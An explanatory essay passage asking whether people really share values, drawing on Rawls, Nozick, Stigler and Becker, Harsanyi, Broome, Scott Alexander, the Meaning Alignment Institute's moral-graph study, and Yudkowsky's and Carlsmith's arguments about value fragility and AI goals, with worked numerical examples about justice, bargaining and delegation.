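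Dworkin's example suggests the best way to make the reply about justice. Perhaps Ines and Karl both want whatever justice really requires and are trying to work out what that is. The *Moral Reasoning* entry describes desires of this kind, which Rawls called principle-dependent. For example, someone may want to bear their fair share of society's burdens, and nobody can describe that desire without using a principle of fairness.

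The second question in the table can help to show whether Ines has such a desire. Suppose a philosopher convinced her that justice doesn't require children to start out equal. If she then lost interest in the tax, equal starts were her specification of justice. If she kept campaigning, she wanted equal starts for their own sake, and "justice" was her label for them. Even in the first case, she and Karl share only the aim of getting justice right. Until one persuades the other, they will vote against each other, and they can't use statistics to settle which of them is mistaken.

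The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some arguments of this kind would never end. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) he discussed concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use is disputed. Each stands for a valued achievement complex enough that people can rank its parts differently, and each side knows that others reject its use of the word. To rule out cases where two sides merely use one word for two things, Gallie required their uses to descend from a common exemplar, an original example whose authority all sides accept.

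It isn't clear that justice has a single exemplar, but Ines and Karl agree about many clear cases. Both think it is unjust to punish someone known to be innocent, or for a judge to take a bribe. This agreement is some reason to think they are arguing about the same thing. But it doesn't settle what they should do about inheritance, and people who share a contested concept share an argument about it as much as they share a value.

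Rawls and his Harvard colleague Robert Nozick show how far apart people can be when they weight justice alike. Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions, and held that societies must reform or abolish unjust laws, however efficient those laws are. Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by saying that people have rights which no person or group may violate. Neither would have traded justice for a richer society, and both would presumably have rated justice at the top of the scale on a questionnaire.

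To find principles of justice, Rawls asks what people would agree to if they didn't know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties first. They would then allow inequalities only if positions were open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities were to the greatest benefit of the worst off. He supports inheritance taxes to stop concentrated wealth from undermining political liberty and equal opportunity.

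Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from someone entitled to give it, however unequal the result. In his best-known example, a million people each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. They all paid willingly with their own money, so Nozick saw no injustice for a tax to correct. He compared taxing earnings to forced labour.

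Evidence that a redistributive tax left the worst off poorer would give Rawls a reason to oppose it. Nozick would oppose the tax whatever its effect on the poor, unless it made up for some past injustice. Changing how much weight they give justice would not bring them together either. If both cared about it twice as much, they would only disagree more fiercely. Rawls and Nozick show that people's ideas of justice can differ this much, though the survey answers on equality and fairness don't establish whether ordinary people's ideas do.

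Some conceptions of justice require less agreement. Schmidtz (2024) treats justice as traffic management. Traffic rules let drivers reach different destinations without colliding, and no one has to approve of where the others are going. This conception suits Clara and Tom well, but it helps Ines and Karl less because they disagree about the rules.

So the reply fails for justice, except where the dispute is really about facts. Argument can still change what people think is just. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier position inadequate and proposed that people should be free to leave what they had earned, but not what they had inherited. Karl, who defends the right to pass on what one has earned, might come to agree. He would then want a tax on fortunes that are passed down a second time, although he had learned no new facts about taxes and cared about justice as much as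 before.

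## Would a deeper description show that people want the same things after all?

Ines and Karl might come to agree about inheritance by arguing, but some writers think that people like them have wanted much the same things all along. On this view, people's values look different only because we describe their wants badly. Some economists look for more basic wants beneath the everyday ones. Others count people's tastes and histories as part of the options those people rank. A more recent proposal is to ask people for much more detail about how they choose.

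### Shared tastes and different skills

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that tastes don't "differ importantly between people". They take their title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone, so there is nothing to dispute. Most people take the saying to mean that an argument is over once it comes down to taste.

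Their theory distinguishes the goods people buy from the "commodities" they ultimately want. A household makes commodities, such as music appreciation, out of goods, time and skill. In the theory, everyone has the same taste for commodities, but making them costs some people more than it costs others. A commodity's shadow price is the cost of making one more unit of it.

Music is their first example. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker think the taste stays the same and the price falls. In their model, the amount of music appreciation a person produces is

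$$M = M(t, S)$$

where $t$ is the time spent on music and $S$ is "music capital", the skill a person has built up through education and earlier listening. More capital makes each hour more productive.

Suppose appreciation is $t \times S$, and an hour is worth £20 to both Clara, the pianist, and Tom, the climber. If Clara's music capital is 4 and Tom's is 1, an hour of listening gives her four units of appreciation at £5 each and gives him one unit at £20. Clara will therefore listen to more music than Tom even if they like appreciation equally. In the full model, listening is cheaper still for the young, because an hour now makes many later hours more productive.

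The theory treats the specific things people choose as inputs to something more general that they want. In Stigler and Becker's example, jewellery, large cars, furs, elaborate parties and a respected occupation can all produce prestige. That seems right for prestige, since people often do switch to whatever impresses others most cheaply. The theory is harder to apply to justice, because Karl's opposition to inheritance tax doesn't come from being bad at turning tax into justice.

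Stigler and Becker say that their thesis doesn't permit "direct proof" and that economists should judge it by how useful it is. It does lead to some predictions, such as that a tax should have little effect on addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good, such as heroin, and a larger effect on use of a beneficially addictive one, such as music. But this prediction requires only that each person's tastes stay the same over time, so it could be true even if no two people had the same tastes.

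The same is true of most of the paper, which discusses addiction, habit, advertising and fashion, all cases where tastes seem to change. On differences between people, Stigler and Becker mainly assert that nobody has explained any significant behaviour by assuming them. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is the kind of difference their theory would need to explain.

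An article in Mises Daily objects that they rule out changes in taste by definition, relabelling them as changes in "consumption capital". One can relabel differences between people in the same way. Suppose someone's enjoyment of $t$ hours of music is $a \times S \times \sqrt{t}$, where $a$ is how much they care about appreciation and $S$ is their skill at producing it. Only the product of $a$ and $S$ affects their choices, so a person with $a = 1$ and $S = 4$ behaves exactly like a person with $a = 4$ and $S = 1$.

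To tell these two people apart, a researcher would need a separate measure of skill, such as a test of how well they can follow a fugue. If two sisters had the same lessons, test scores and income, but one loved music and the other was bored by it, the researcher would naturally conclude that their tastes differ. Stigler and Becker could reply that the bored sister lacks some skill the test missed. But if they always gave that reply, no evidence could count against their claim, and "people share tastes" would only be another way of describing what people do.

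### Including the causes of a preference

The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, also thinks that people have "much the same basic desires", though the desires vary in strength. His list, which expands one by the philosopher Derek Parfit, includes comfort, security, freedom, friendship, knowledge, beauty and worthwhile accomplishments, so it overlaps heavily with Frankena's. But Harsanyi adds that people may have very different preferences between ways of satisfying the same desire, such as which job they want.

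In earlier work he argued that people agree at another level, in their extended preferences. These rank combinations of circumstances and personal characteristics, including tastes. Karl's ordinary preference is to run a haulage firm rather than compose. His extended preferences also cover whether he would rather run the firm with his own tastes or compose with Ines's. Economists became interested in these rankings as a way to compare how well off different people are. If everyone ranked the combinations alike, we could use the shared ranking to decide whether Ines or Karl has the better life.

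Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs Harsanyi's argument roughly as follows:

1. People's preferences have causes, such as their genes and upbringing.
2. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences.
3. We can include all these causes in the packages that people rank.
4. Nothing is then left to make people rank the packages differently, so everyone has the same extended preferences.

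Broome thinks the last step is a mistake. A cause of a preference determines how someone ranks things, while an object of a preference is one of the things they rank. Karl's upbringing can be both, but including it among the objects doesn't stop it from being a cause.

Broome illustrates this with a person whose preferences between comfort, $c$, and excitement, $e$, depend on their age, $t$:

$$U(c, e; t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right)\log e$$

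With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and natural logarithms, $U$ is 3.77 at the age of 20 and 3.93 at 60. This increase doesn't mean the person would like to be older. Dividing the formula by $t/100$ gives another that ranks combinations of comfort and excitement just as $U$ does at each age, but its value falls from 18.85 at 20 to 6.55 at 60. Neither formula shows whether the person wants to be old, because age appears in them only as a cause of the person's preferences.

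Similarly, when Karl considers a package that includes Ines's upbringing, he still judges it by the values his own upbringing gave him. Broome says he would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite, and he doesn't think either need be irrational or misinformed.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, agree with Broome and add that two people can disagree even about which life to prefer for someone whose tastes are fixed. In their example, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would still rather live as an academic and leave them frustrated, a preference Neil would not share.

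Broome considers another argument for Harsanyi's conclusion. How good it would be to live Ines's life, with her entire personality, doesn't depend on who is asking, so perhaps everyone who is rational and well informed should rank that life in the same place. Broome accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion, because he doubts that any objective scale fully ranks different goods, such as knowledge and a luxurious lifestyle, against each other. If no such scale exists, people can weight these goods differently without making a mistake.

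Without the last step, Harsanyi's argument shows only that someone with exactly Karl's genes and history would want what Karl wants. Even if the argument had worked, it wouldn't have helped anyone choose a present for Karl, because whether he enjoys it depends on the tastes he already has.

In the later paper, Harsanyi asks people who compare two lives to set aside their own attitudes as far as they can, like a historian with strong political views who tries to write fairly. He expects their conclusions to be close most of the time. He may well be right, but this agreement wouldn't show that people share values, because they set their own values aside to reach it.

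### Facts, politics and matters of degree

In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes the more modest claim that people have some real differences in values but that political opponents greatly exaggerate them.

One reason is that many disputes are about facts, such as whether foreign aid props up corrupt governments.

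People also rarely follow the principles they state. Alexander has never heard people who say that foreigners count as much as compatriots seriously propose moving most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, to clinics in Africa. Some people who say that money should stay at home have given to victims of foreign disasters. He thinks that people start with a jumble of reactions and extract a principle later. Two men may therefore behave in the same way but state conflicting principles. Suppose both care more about their wives than about strangers, and both give a little to African charities. One ignores his feelings about his wife and concludes that we must help everyone equally. The other ignores his donation and concludes that we must put those closest to us first.

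Opinions also shift with politics. Alexander says that half of the American liberals who now find opposition to immigration incomprehensible opposed immigration themselves ten years earlier. Liberals and conservatives swapped sides on states' rights when the national government changed its position on gay marriage.

He pictures the differences that remain as a bell curve. On foreign aid, a few people would send almost everything abroad, a few would send nothing, and most are somewhere in between. He expects that nearly everyone has some instinct to favour their own people and some to help outsiders.

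This picture is about weights rather than specifics, and is close to the idea that people share a list of values and differ only in emphasis. But people at opposite ends of a continuous scale can still be far apart, and Alexander accepts that people have to fight over the size of the aid budget. The shifts in opinion are also weak evidence of shared values, because a party's average view can change when people join or leave it. And someone who changes sides on immigration when it becomes convenient may never have had a settled value on the matter to share with the other side.

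Alexander thinks some differences in what people specifically want are real, and those examples are the most relevant here. He considers himself an environmentalist, but he would accept the extinction of half of all species in return for something useful, as long as the lost species were obscure ones such as snails and sponges. He would also let all the large, popular animals live only in zoos in return for beautiful forests that people could enjoy. This horrifies other environmentalists, including some who agree with him on every political issue that people actually debate. He and they could all rate protecting the environment 7, but he wants nature mainly for people to enjoy, while they want the species to exist whether or not anyone enjoys them.

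In about a dozen conversations, Alexander also disagreed with a former girlfriend about whether it is good to create extra happy people, though their politics were almost identical. These cases support his view that differences in values don't follow party lines. They also count against the idea that people with the same weights have the same values, because the environmentalists differed within a category, and ordinary politics had never revealed the difference.

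### Asking for more detail

The philosopher Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, instead looks for agreement in less abstract descriptions. He thinks people agree more when they describe exactly what they pay attention to when making a choice than when they use slogans.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing, excluding those that matter only as means. For example, when you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you may consider whether it is open and whether it allows the closeness you value, but only the second counts. By this definition, honesty is several values, because one honest person attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how his words might mislead, and another to whether what she says feels true to her.

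They wanted to find values that could guide an AI chatbot, so they recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework asks how to make him behave. In the third, the user asks which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

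Each participant answered questions from the language model GPT-4 about what mattered in responding, and GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card". Ninety-seven per cent of participants completed a card, including some who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". Participants then looked at other people's cards and picked the ones that seemed wise to apply. Finally, they read three stories written by GPT-4, in which a character moved from one value to another, and judged whether the character had become wiser.

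When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value. In about 4 per cent of cases, the researchers couldn't reconcile two conflicting values and left the conflict out. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had a fair position in the graph.

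These high percentages are about the process. People can feel well represented, and accept where their value ended up, without agreeing with one another. The cards were quite varied, even when people with a similar experience answered the same question in detail. In 60 of the conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. Their cards expressed 20 different values, and the most common, "informed autonomy", came up in only 22 per cent of the conversations.

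The evidence of agreement comes mainly from the arrows, and an arrow needs only a majority. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make each change sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Giving half the participants a story with the same two values swapped would help measure this effect.

People may also have agreed because the cards were about something other than the original dispute. On the abortion question, one card was about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience. An adviser could easily do both, but neither card settles whether she should have the abortion or whether the law should let her.

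Edelman accepts much of this in *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He rephrases part of the slogan "My Body, My Choice" as the idea that people have their own information about their lives and grow by wrestling with their own decisions. The host, Spencer Greenberg, points out that this version leaves out the conclusion about abortion. Edelman agrees and says preferences vary much more widely than values do.

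Greenberg also raises a harder case. Some people think dying instantly and painlessly would be horrible, while others would mind only the effect on the people they left behind. Edelman doubts that this is a difference in values in his sense, because he looks for values in choices that people have found meaningful. He grants that some people find security very meaningful and others daring, but thinks that most can relate to both in different amounts. This is the familiar claim that people share the categories but weight them differently, and the study didn't test it.

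*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from AI systems to institutions such as companies and markets. It argues that a ranking of options leaves out people's reasons. In a dispute over free speech, a ranking records only which side each group favours, although one group may be defending the search for truth and the other human dignity. The paper proposes "thick models of value" that would record such reasons, but describes the models as "still mostly theoretical". Knowing people's reasons would make it easier to argue with those people, whether or not their reasons were alike.

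### Agreement and choice

If two people fit the same description and face the same options but still choose differently, the description alone can't determine what they choose. Stigler and Becker add skills and prices to explain the difference, and Alexander often adds beliefs about facts. Anyone who wants to predict what the two people will do has to account for how they differ in these respects.

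If we describe what people want in general enough terms, everyone wants the same thing. Mises Daily suggests that Stigler and Becker could reduce all their commodities to a single made-up good called "tractability", which people want as much of as they can get. Everyone would then agree on the value of tractability, but we couldn't use that fact to predict anything.

More specific descriptions of what Ines and Karl want say more about how they will vote on inheritance tax, but they agree on fewer of them:

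| Description | Whom it fits | What it says about their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants as much tractability as possible | Both | Nothing |
| Wants justice | Both | The tax will matter to them |
| Wants to hear from the families affected before deciding | Perhaps both | Nothing about which side they will take |
| Wants all children to start out equal | Ines | She will support a higher tax |
| Wants people to be free to pass on what they earned | Karl | He will oppose the tax |

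Wanting to hear from the families is the kind of detail Edelman looks for. It is more specific than wanting justice, and it would help predict how Ines and Karl would run a public meeting about the tax, but not how they would vote. People on either side can want to hear from the families, and Ines and Karl could listen carefully to the same ones and still vote differently.

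## When is agreement on broad categories enough?

How much people need to agree depends on what they do together. Ines and Karl's disagreement about inheritance tax matters a great deal if they have to write a tax law together, but hardly at all if they only live on the same street. For some purposes people don't even need to give the categories the same weights, while for others they need to agree on much more than that.

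### Living side by side

Neighbours mostly need compatible aims, and it often helps if the specific things they value differ. Suppose Clara, who plays the piano for four hours a day, lives in a building that allows music for six. If she shares her flat with Tom, the climber, her practice fits within the six hours. If she shares it with another pianist who practises as much as she does, they need eight hours on one piano and have only six. The other pianist is therefore harder for Clara to live with than Tom, despite having more in common with her.

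People who value different specific things can still come into conflict. A man downstairs who loves silence doesn't want Clara's piano, but her playing disturbs him. Neighbours therefore have to agree on some specifics, namely rules about noise, property and safety.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Being Nicer than Clippy* that people can live together well on little more than such rules. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people whose one oddity is spending their money on making paperclips, which they store in their garages and back gardens. Carlsmith doesn't see why this should trouble the neighbours, who include a stamp collector and a man who watches bad television all day.

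It would trouble people with what Carlsmith calls meddling preferences, which concern what others do with their own time and property. People who agree on categories can still have such preferences. Two devout families may both rate tradition 7, and each may want the other to give up its tradition and adopt theirs.

Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip makers grow rich by honest means until they own nearly everything. Everyone else is safe and has plenty of room, but most of the world's resources go into paperclips. He would consider that a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property. So rules may be enough to keep the peace without determining how people use their resources.

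### Wanting the same thing for oneself

Some categories are self-regarding, meaning that each person wants the good for themselves. Carlsmith's example is two complete egoists, Bob and Sally. They could get the same profile on a questionnaire, even though each wants things only for themselves.

How far their aims conflict depends on the good. Suppose two sisters, Vera and Ruth, inherit a company. Both give one category a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, and they agree completely about the second. Under the same assumptions as before, the formula for the correlation between two people's overall scores gives these results:

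| What the heavier category covers | Correlation within it | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A clean river beside the factory | 1 | 1 |
| Each sister's own pleasure, which doesn't affect the other's | 0 | 0.31 |
| Each sister's own control of the company | −1 | −0.38 |

The sisters' weights are equal in every row. In the last row, they want opposite things because Ruth loses every voting share that Vera gains. If both cut the weight on control to 0.2 and gave the other category 0.8, the correlation would rise to 0.88. If Ruth didn't care about control at all, she could let Vera run the company, although their profiles would then differ. How much each sister wants control is a better predictor of whether they will fight than how closely their weights match.

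Scarcity can make people compete over other categories too. Two mothers who both put their own child's education first come into conflict if they apply for the last place at the same school. More school places would end that conflict, but greater wealth doesn't end all such conflicts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, points out that people may want positional goods, which are worth having only if one has more than somebody else. If two collectors each want the larger collection, enlarging both collections satisfies at most one of them.

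### One law or one budget

For some joint decisions, people who weight the broad categories alike need to agree on little else. Members of a council setting a speed limit, for example, already agree that fewer deaths and shorter journeys are better. Once they also agree on the facts, they only have to decide how much extra travel time to accept for each death prevented. If they would accept the same amount, they will choose the same limit.

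On inheritance tax, by contrast, Ines and Karl have to settle the specifics, because they agree on how much justice matters but disagree about what it requires. Budgets are often easier because people can divide them. Ana and Ben could spend half of a leisure fund on an orchestra and half on a climbing wall, if half the money buys a usable wall.

People can also trade across issues. In Forethought's example, Bob takes up recycling, which matters to Annie, and in return she stops dropping litter, which bothers him. This works because they care about different things. Suppose Ines and Karl lead two parties in coalition talks, and disagree about inheritance tax and about banning lorries from city centres. Each leader will get their way on one issue:

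| Weights (tax, lorries) | Ines wins on tax | Karl wins on lorries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines 0.7, 0.3; Karl 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Both 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With different weights, both leaders get what matters most to them. With equal weights, one of them has to lose on the main issue.

Forethought similarly argues that people who care about the same domain can have little to offer each other if they want different things within it. For example, Annie and Bob both prize worship but follow different gods, and no single act of worship honours both. Either could probably strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

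Under majority rule, a disagreement over specifics can hurt the minority. Forethought warns that a majority may ban something that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. In a town where most people get their pleasure from football, voters might close the only concert hall, even though the concertgoers care about pleasure as much as the football fans do.

### Handing over the decision

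People sometimes let someone else decide instead of deciding together. Clara can safely let Tom choose a restaurant because the worst likely result is a dull dinner. She should be more careful about giving him her savings to spend on "achievement", and more careful still if he would pursue it with all his energy and she couldn't stop him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) presents an extreme version of this worry. Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argues that a future shaped by a powerful AI would be almost worthless unless the AI had inherited human values in detail. He says that human value has many dimensions, and that losing even one of them would, in some cases, ruin everything.

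Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has nearly every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Novelty is only part of one entry on Frankena's list, yet Yudkowsky thinks a future that kept all the rest would be worth nothing without it. In another of his examples, a mind feels as if it has made discoveries and helped friends but has done neither. In a third, the discoveries are real but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

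Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that a successful mind need not share the human liking for novelty. In his view, trying new things is useful only up to a point, so most minds with a fixed goal would explore until they had found a good option and then mostly stick to it. He thinks people want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, whatever purpose seeking novelty first served in evolution.

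The additive model doesn't support his conclusion. If ten goods each have a weight of 0.1, a future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on novelty totals 0.9. It would be worthless only if the goods combined more like numbers multiplied together, where a single 0 makes the product 0. That may be right for some goods. A friendship that consists of one perfect afternoon, repeated forever, hardly seems to be a friendship. But the examples rely on intuitions that not everyone shares. Greta, who dislikes novelty in itself, might find the repeated afternoon appealing.

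### From AI systems to other people

Carlsmith considers cases like Greta's in another essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Some of his friends think that endlessly repeating the best experience would be fine, or that a pleasant illusion is as good as the real thing. If they still thought so after careful reflection, and had the power to remake the universe, Yudkowsky would have to regard the result much as he regards a universe full of paperclips, his standard example of what an AI with the wrong goal might make.

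Carlsmith asks why the argument for fragility should apply to AI systems and not to people. Yudkowsky says that a mind's false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, but that nothing corrects its goals in the same way. An AI that resolves conflicts among its goals could therefore end up with almost any goals. People also have conflicting goals and resolve them differently. Carlsmith accepts that people resemble one another more than they resemble an AI, since they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but says nobody has shown that the resemblance is close enough to exempt them from the argument.

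Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with great power, and not even their own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He expects that a great many people with that power would make a far better future than one of paperclips. But he argues that anyone who relies on the fragility claim needs to explain why it doesn't set people against each other.

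### Why agreement can fail at the extremes

People mostly learn what they have in common from ordinary choices, which may reveal little about how they would choose in extreme cases. If Omar and Rosa had only ever had months with three or fewer new things, they would have thought they had the same taste for novelty, and their disagreement about months with more would have surprised them.

Moral theories can diverge in the same way. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. Both will support a new hospital. Carlsmith observes that, with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty universe. He quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with the trains of the San Francisco Bay Area, where several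 lines share a stretch of track and then run to distant towns. Which line passengers take matters only if they travel past the shared stretch.

Forethought describes how this could happen within a single category, well-being. Some people think a good life consists of pleasant experiences, and others think it consists of getting what you want. Both groups favour better health because it helps with either. But as technology lets people pursue each aim more exactly, the most pleasant life might become one of unvarying bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. The two groups would then recommend very different lives.

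Searching harder for the best option isn't enough to produce such a split. Suppose Clara's and Tom's scores for a set of options follow bell curves and correlate at 0.9. Tom's favourite of a thousand options will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average for him and about 2.9 for her. With a million options, the figures are about 4.9 and 4.4. Clara loses slightly more when Tom chooses from the larger set, but she still gets 90 per cent of what her own favourite would give her.

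Clara loses nearly everything only if the correlation between her scores and Tom's breaks down among the extreme options. Writers on AI call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it). If the two sets of scores are unrelated at the extremes, Tom's favourite will be no better for Clara, on average, than an extreme option picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument needs much more detail about when and why correlations break down. Without that detail, no one can tell whether a difference like Clara and Tom's would be harmless or disastrous.

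### Care, bargaining and convergence

One reason for hope is that people care about one another's preferences. Carlsmith calls this niceness and describes it as giving some intrinsic weight to what others want. A nice person with great power over Clara would let her keep her piano even if they didn't share her love of it. Carlsmith doesn't think niceness means serving every preference, since some people enjoy hurting others.

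Whether slight concern for others is enough depends on how much people gain from extra resources. Suppose Tom controls everything, and gives his own aims a weight of 0.95 and Clara's 0.05. If the benefit to each of them rises with the logarithm of their resources, so that each doubling helps equally, he does best by giving her 5 per cent of the total, which is still a lot. If every unit of resources is as useful as the last, he does best by keeping them all, because each unit counts for 0.95 if he keeps it and 0.05 if he gives it to her. People with modest needs can therefore rely on others' slight concern for them much more than people whose aims have no limit can.

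Bargaining could help even people who don't care about each other. Forethought describes one group that wants a much improved version of ordinary life and another that wants as much total happiness as possible. The first could have our galaxy and the second all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. But if both groups always want more, and want different things from the same resources, neither gains much from a deal. Forethought also warns that someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who cares about them.

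Bargaining also requires each side to have some power. Carlsmith suggests that the danger in the fragility argument comes from imagining that a single agent controls everything. People have never had identical values, and they get along partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from having absolute power. One reader of his essay argues that having more people with different values around isn't always bad for us, since most of us are probably better off among eight billion people than among 800 million. This is a good argument about neighbours and trading partners, who each keep some power, but it doesn't apply to anyone who has already handed over all of theirs.

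The most ambitious reply is that human values would converge if people reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". In its favour, many disputes rest on mistakes about facts or logic, which reflection can remove. Forethought expects advanced AI to help with that but still doubts that people would converge. It compares reflection to walking: two people who start in the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best.

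The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws them towards the same place. If there are moral truths that anyone can discover by reflecting, those truths might draw people towards the same values. Forethought replies that such truths could turn out to be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't act on them. It also doubts that most people want to follow wherever reflection leads. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after years of thought, they would see no justification for putting their partner first. Nobody has reflected for long enough to test either view, so relying on convergence is unwise when a decision can't be reversed.

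### Counting only what nearly everyone agrees on

Another response is to reserve "human values" for what nearly everyone agrees on. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* develops a similar idea for AI systems that have to learn what people value. It starts from the moral intuitions that people share because they evolved as one social species. Some of these give clear answers, such as that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. On other questions, people's intuitions conflict or give no answer.

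The shared intuitions therefore give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Suppose a government is considering four rates of inheritance tax and two ways of persecuting a minority. If everyone agrees only that any of the tax rates is better than either kind of persecution, then 4! × 2! = 48 of the 720 possible rankings of the six policies fit that agreement. The agreement rules out more than nine tenths of the rankings, including all those with persecution at the top. But Ines's and Karl's rankings are both among the 48, and any of the four tax rates could still come first.

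Adding fairness to the shared values wouldn't narrow the choice, because Ines and Karl both favour fairness but disagree about what is fair. Agreement also doesn't make a value good. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay says that people are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, a trait that evolution also gave us and that many would rather be without.

An area of agreement is more useful for setting limits than for choosing a goal. Clara could give Tom her savings on the condition that he not use them for anything almost everyone would condemn. He couldn't hire a gang, but he could spend all the money on an expedition to the Himalayas.
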